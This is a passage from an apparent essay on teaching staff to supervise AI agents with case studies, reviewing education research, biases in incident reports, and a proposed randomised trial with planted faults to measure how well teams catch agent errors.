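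*Case-Based Learning in Clinical Biochemistry* describes one of the clearer designs, in which two groups of medical students swapped teaching methods between topics. The group using cases scored higher both times, by 37.9 to 31.2 on the first test and 38.0 to 29.8 on the second. Since the advantage moved with the method, a difference in ability between the groups is unlikely to explain it. In *Application of case-based learning in psychology teaching*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found 15 randomised trials, with 2,172 students in total.

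The results for ethics courses are weaker. According to an abstract in InterNICHE's *Studies Database*, a meta-analysis of 26 evaluations of ethics teaching for scientists found a modest overall effect, although the more successful programmes used cases. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* covered 25 programmes and found minimal effects on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. A later analysis, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, found more encouraging results for focused workshops for professionals, but also considerable problems with how researchers measured success.

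In the Retraction Watch interview *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two reviewers of research-integrity training say many studies measured attitudes or knowledge with unvalidated scales. Some described a course only by the number and length of its sessions, so nobody could repeat it. Training on plagiarism seemed to work better than general training. Deployers might likewise do better to teach staff to check what an access token can do than to teach them to "be responsible". *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) analysed 30 studies and found that students gained more knowledge when they discussed and applied ethical standards.

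Supervising an agent has something in common with both medicine and ethics. Whether a refund fits the policy usually has a right answer, like a diagnosis, so the medical results give some reason to hope that cases could help clerks catch errors. Those results may not carry over, though, because students taking an exam know there is something to find, while a clerk with 300 requests to approve doesn't. The question of who should explain a bad refund to the customer is more like those in an ethics course. Engineering ethics is probably the nearest field, but *Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course* notes that it lacks rigorous research on whether cases work.

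### How cases can mislead

People can still draw the wrong lesson from a good case, partly because incident reports leave out agents that ran without trouble. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias as a limitation of research based on public incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that people systematically under-report harm from AI, and that databases differ in what they count as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, whereas the OECD's monitor has a separate category for events that could plausibly lead to harm.

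Suppose 1,000 companies run similar agents, 900 with an approval checkpoint and 100 without. Nine of the 900 (1%) have a serious failure, and so do five of the 100 (5%). Someone who reads all 14 incident reports will see that most of the failed agents had a checkpoint, and may wrongly conclude that checkpoints don't help.

The obvious remedy is to teach each failure alongside a similar deployment that had no trouble. NYU's two handouts were a step in this direction, since they gave groups a favourable and a critical account of the same software, but Stoyanovich and colleagues don't report whether the groups reached different conclusions. Carnegie Mellon spread students across the database, which kept them from reading only recent incidents, but every page still contained only incidents.

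Knowing how a case ended also changes how people judge the decision, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. Two managers might switch off approvals for refunds under £100 after identical trials, and one might lose £50,000 to a fraudster while the other loses nothing. A class would probably call the first manager reckless, although both knew the same things and took the same risk. Having students commit to a decision before they learn the ending, as in the PocketOS lesson, should reduce this bias, but none of the three studies of teaching about AI tested whether it does. A teacher could measure the bias by telling a random half of the class the ending and asking everyone to rate the decision.

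A vivid case can also draw attention away from more common problems. At £300 a day, the refund agent's ordinary mistakes cost the retailer about £110,000 a year. If a database deletion would cost £500,000 and has a one in 50 chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is £10,000 a year. Staff who have just discussed PocketOS may still spend the whole meeting on backups. Memorable stories could make this worse, since severity and surprise hold people's attention but are poor guides to how often something happens. A teacher could ask the class to estimate each problem's yearly frequency from the company's own records before deciding what to fix. The AI studies have not tested this remedy either.

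Cases also go out of date. Railway changed how its API handled deletions a week after PocketOS lost its database, so a case that presented instant deletion as a current danger would have been wrong almost as soon as anyone could teach it. One partly tested remedy is to have software write new stories as they are needed. Nahar and colleagues' software wrote a sticky story in about 50 seconds, based on the participant's current project. In a separate check of 120 such stories, an AI judge rated 89% as relevant. But the stories are fiction, so they can help people imagine a failure without showing that it has ever happened. For real cases, teachers could date every technical detail and have students check which still hold.

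### A trial that would measure supervision

A better study would randomly assign teams to a class taught with case studies or to a checklist, and count the faults each team catches in an agent's work. Professionals can take part in such studies. In 2010, researchers in Botswana randomly assigned university staff and members of research ethics committees to two versions of online training (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton et al., 2013, *Building research capacity in Botswana*).

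The trial could use teams that already supervise agents at several companies, and run as follows:

1. Both groups train for 75 minutes and learn the same facts about permissions, backups and common errors. One group discusses cases and the other practises using a checklist, so that any difference comes from the method. A third group gets its training after the trial, which would show whether either method is better than nothing.
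2. Each team sets an agent's permissions for a new task. Assessors who don't know how the team trained count the permissions that the task doesn't need.
3. The team reviews 200 actions the agent proposes in a test system, of which ten contain planted faults. Five resemble faults from the training and five are new.
4. Over the next three months, the researchers plant occasional faults in the team's ordinary work, with a block that stops any approved fault from taking effect.

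The new faults matter because a team that catches only familiar ones may have memorised the training examples. The researchers also need to count valid actions that teams reject. If a case-trained team catches seven faults but refuses 40 valid refunds, while a checklist team catches six and refuses four, the retailer would probably prefer the checklist.

The trial would have to be much larger than the AI studies so far. Suppose checklist teams catch 40% of planted faults, about the rate at which managers caught an AI tool's errors in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. If every fault were an independent test, they would need about 384 faults per group. But a careful team will tend to catch several, so ten faults given to one team provide less information than ten given to different teams. With ten faults per team and a modest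 correlation of 0.1 between results from the same team, each group would need 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, times as many faults, which is about 730 faults, or 73 teams.

Doubling the number of faults to 20 per team would only reduce the number of teams needed to 56, and it would make the test less realistic, because a real agent may make one mistake in 200. The fourth step is closer to real conditions, but with so few faults per team it would need a longer period or more teams for a precise answer. It also avoids the problem of missing replies, which both NYU and Nahar and colleagues had, because the company's logs would record what every team did, including teams that found the training useless.

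Staff would have to know that the company plants faults, but not when. The researchers should not show managers individual scores, since people who fear for their jobs might reject anything doubtful during the trial and go back to their old habits afterwards.
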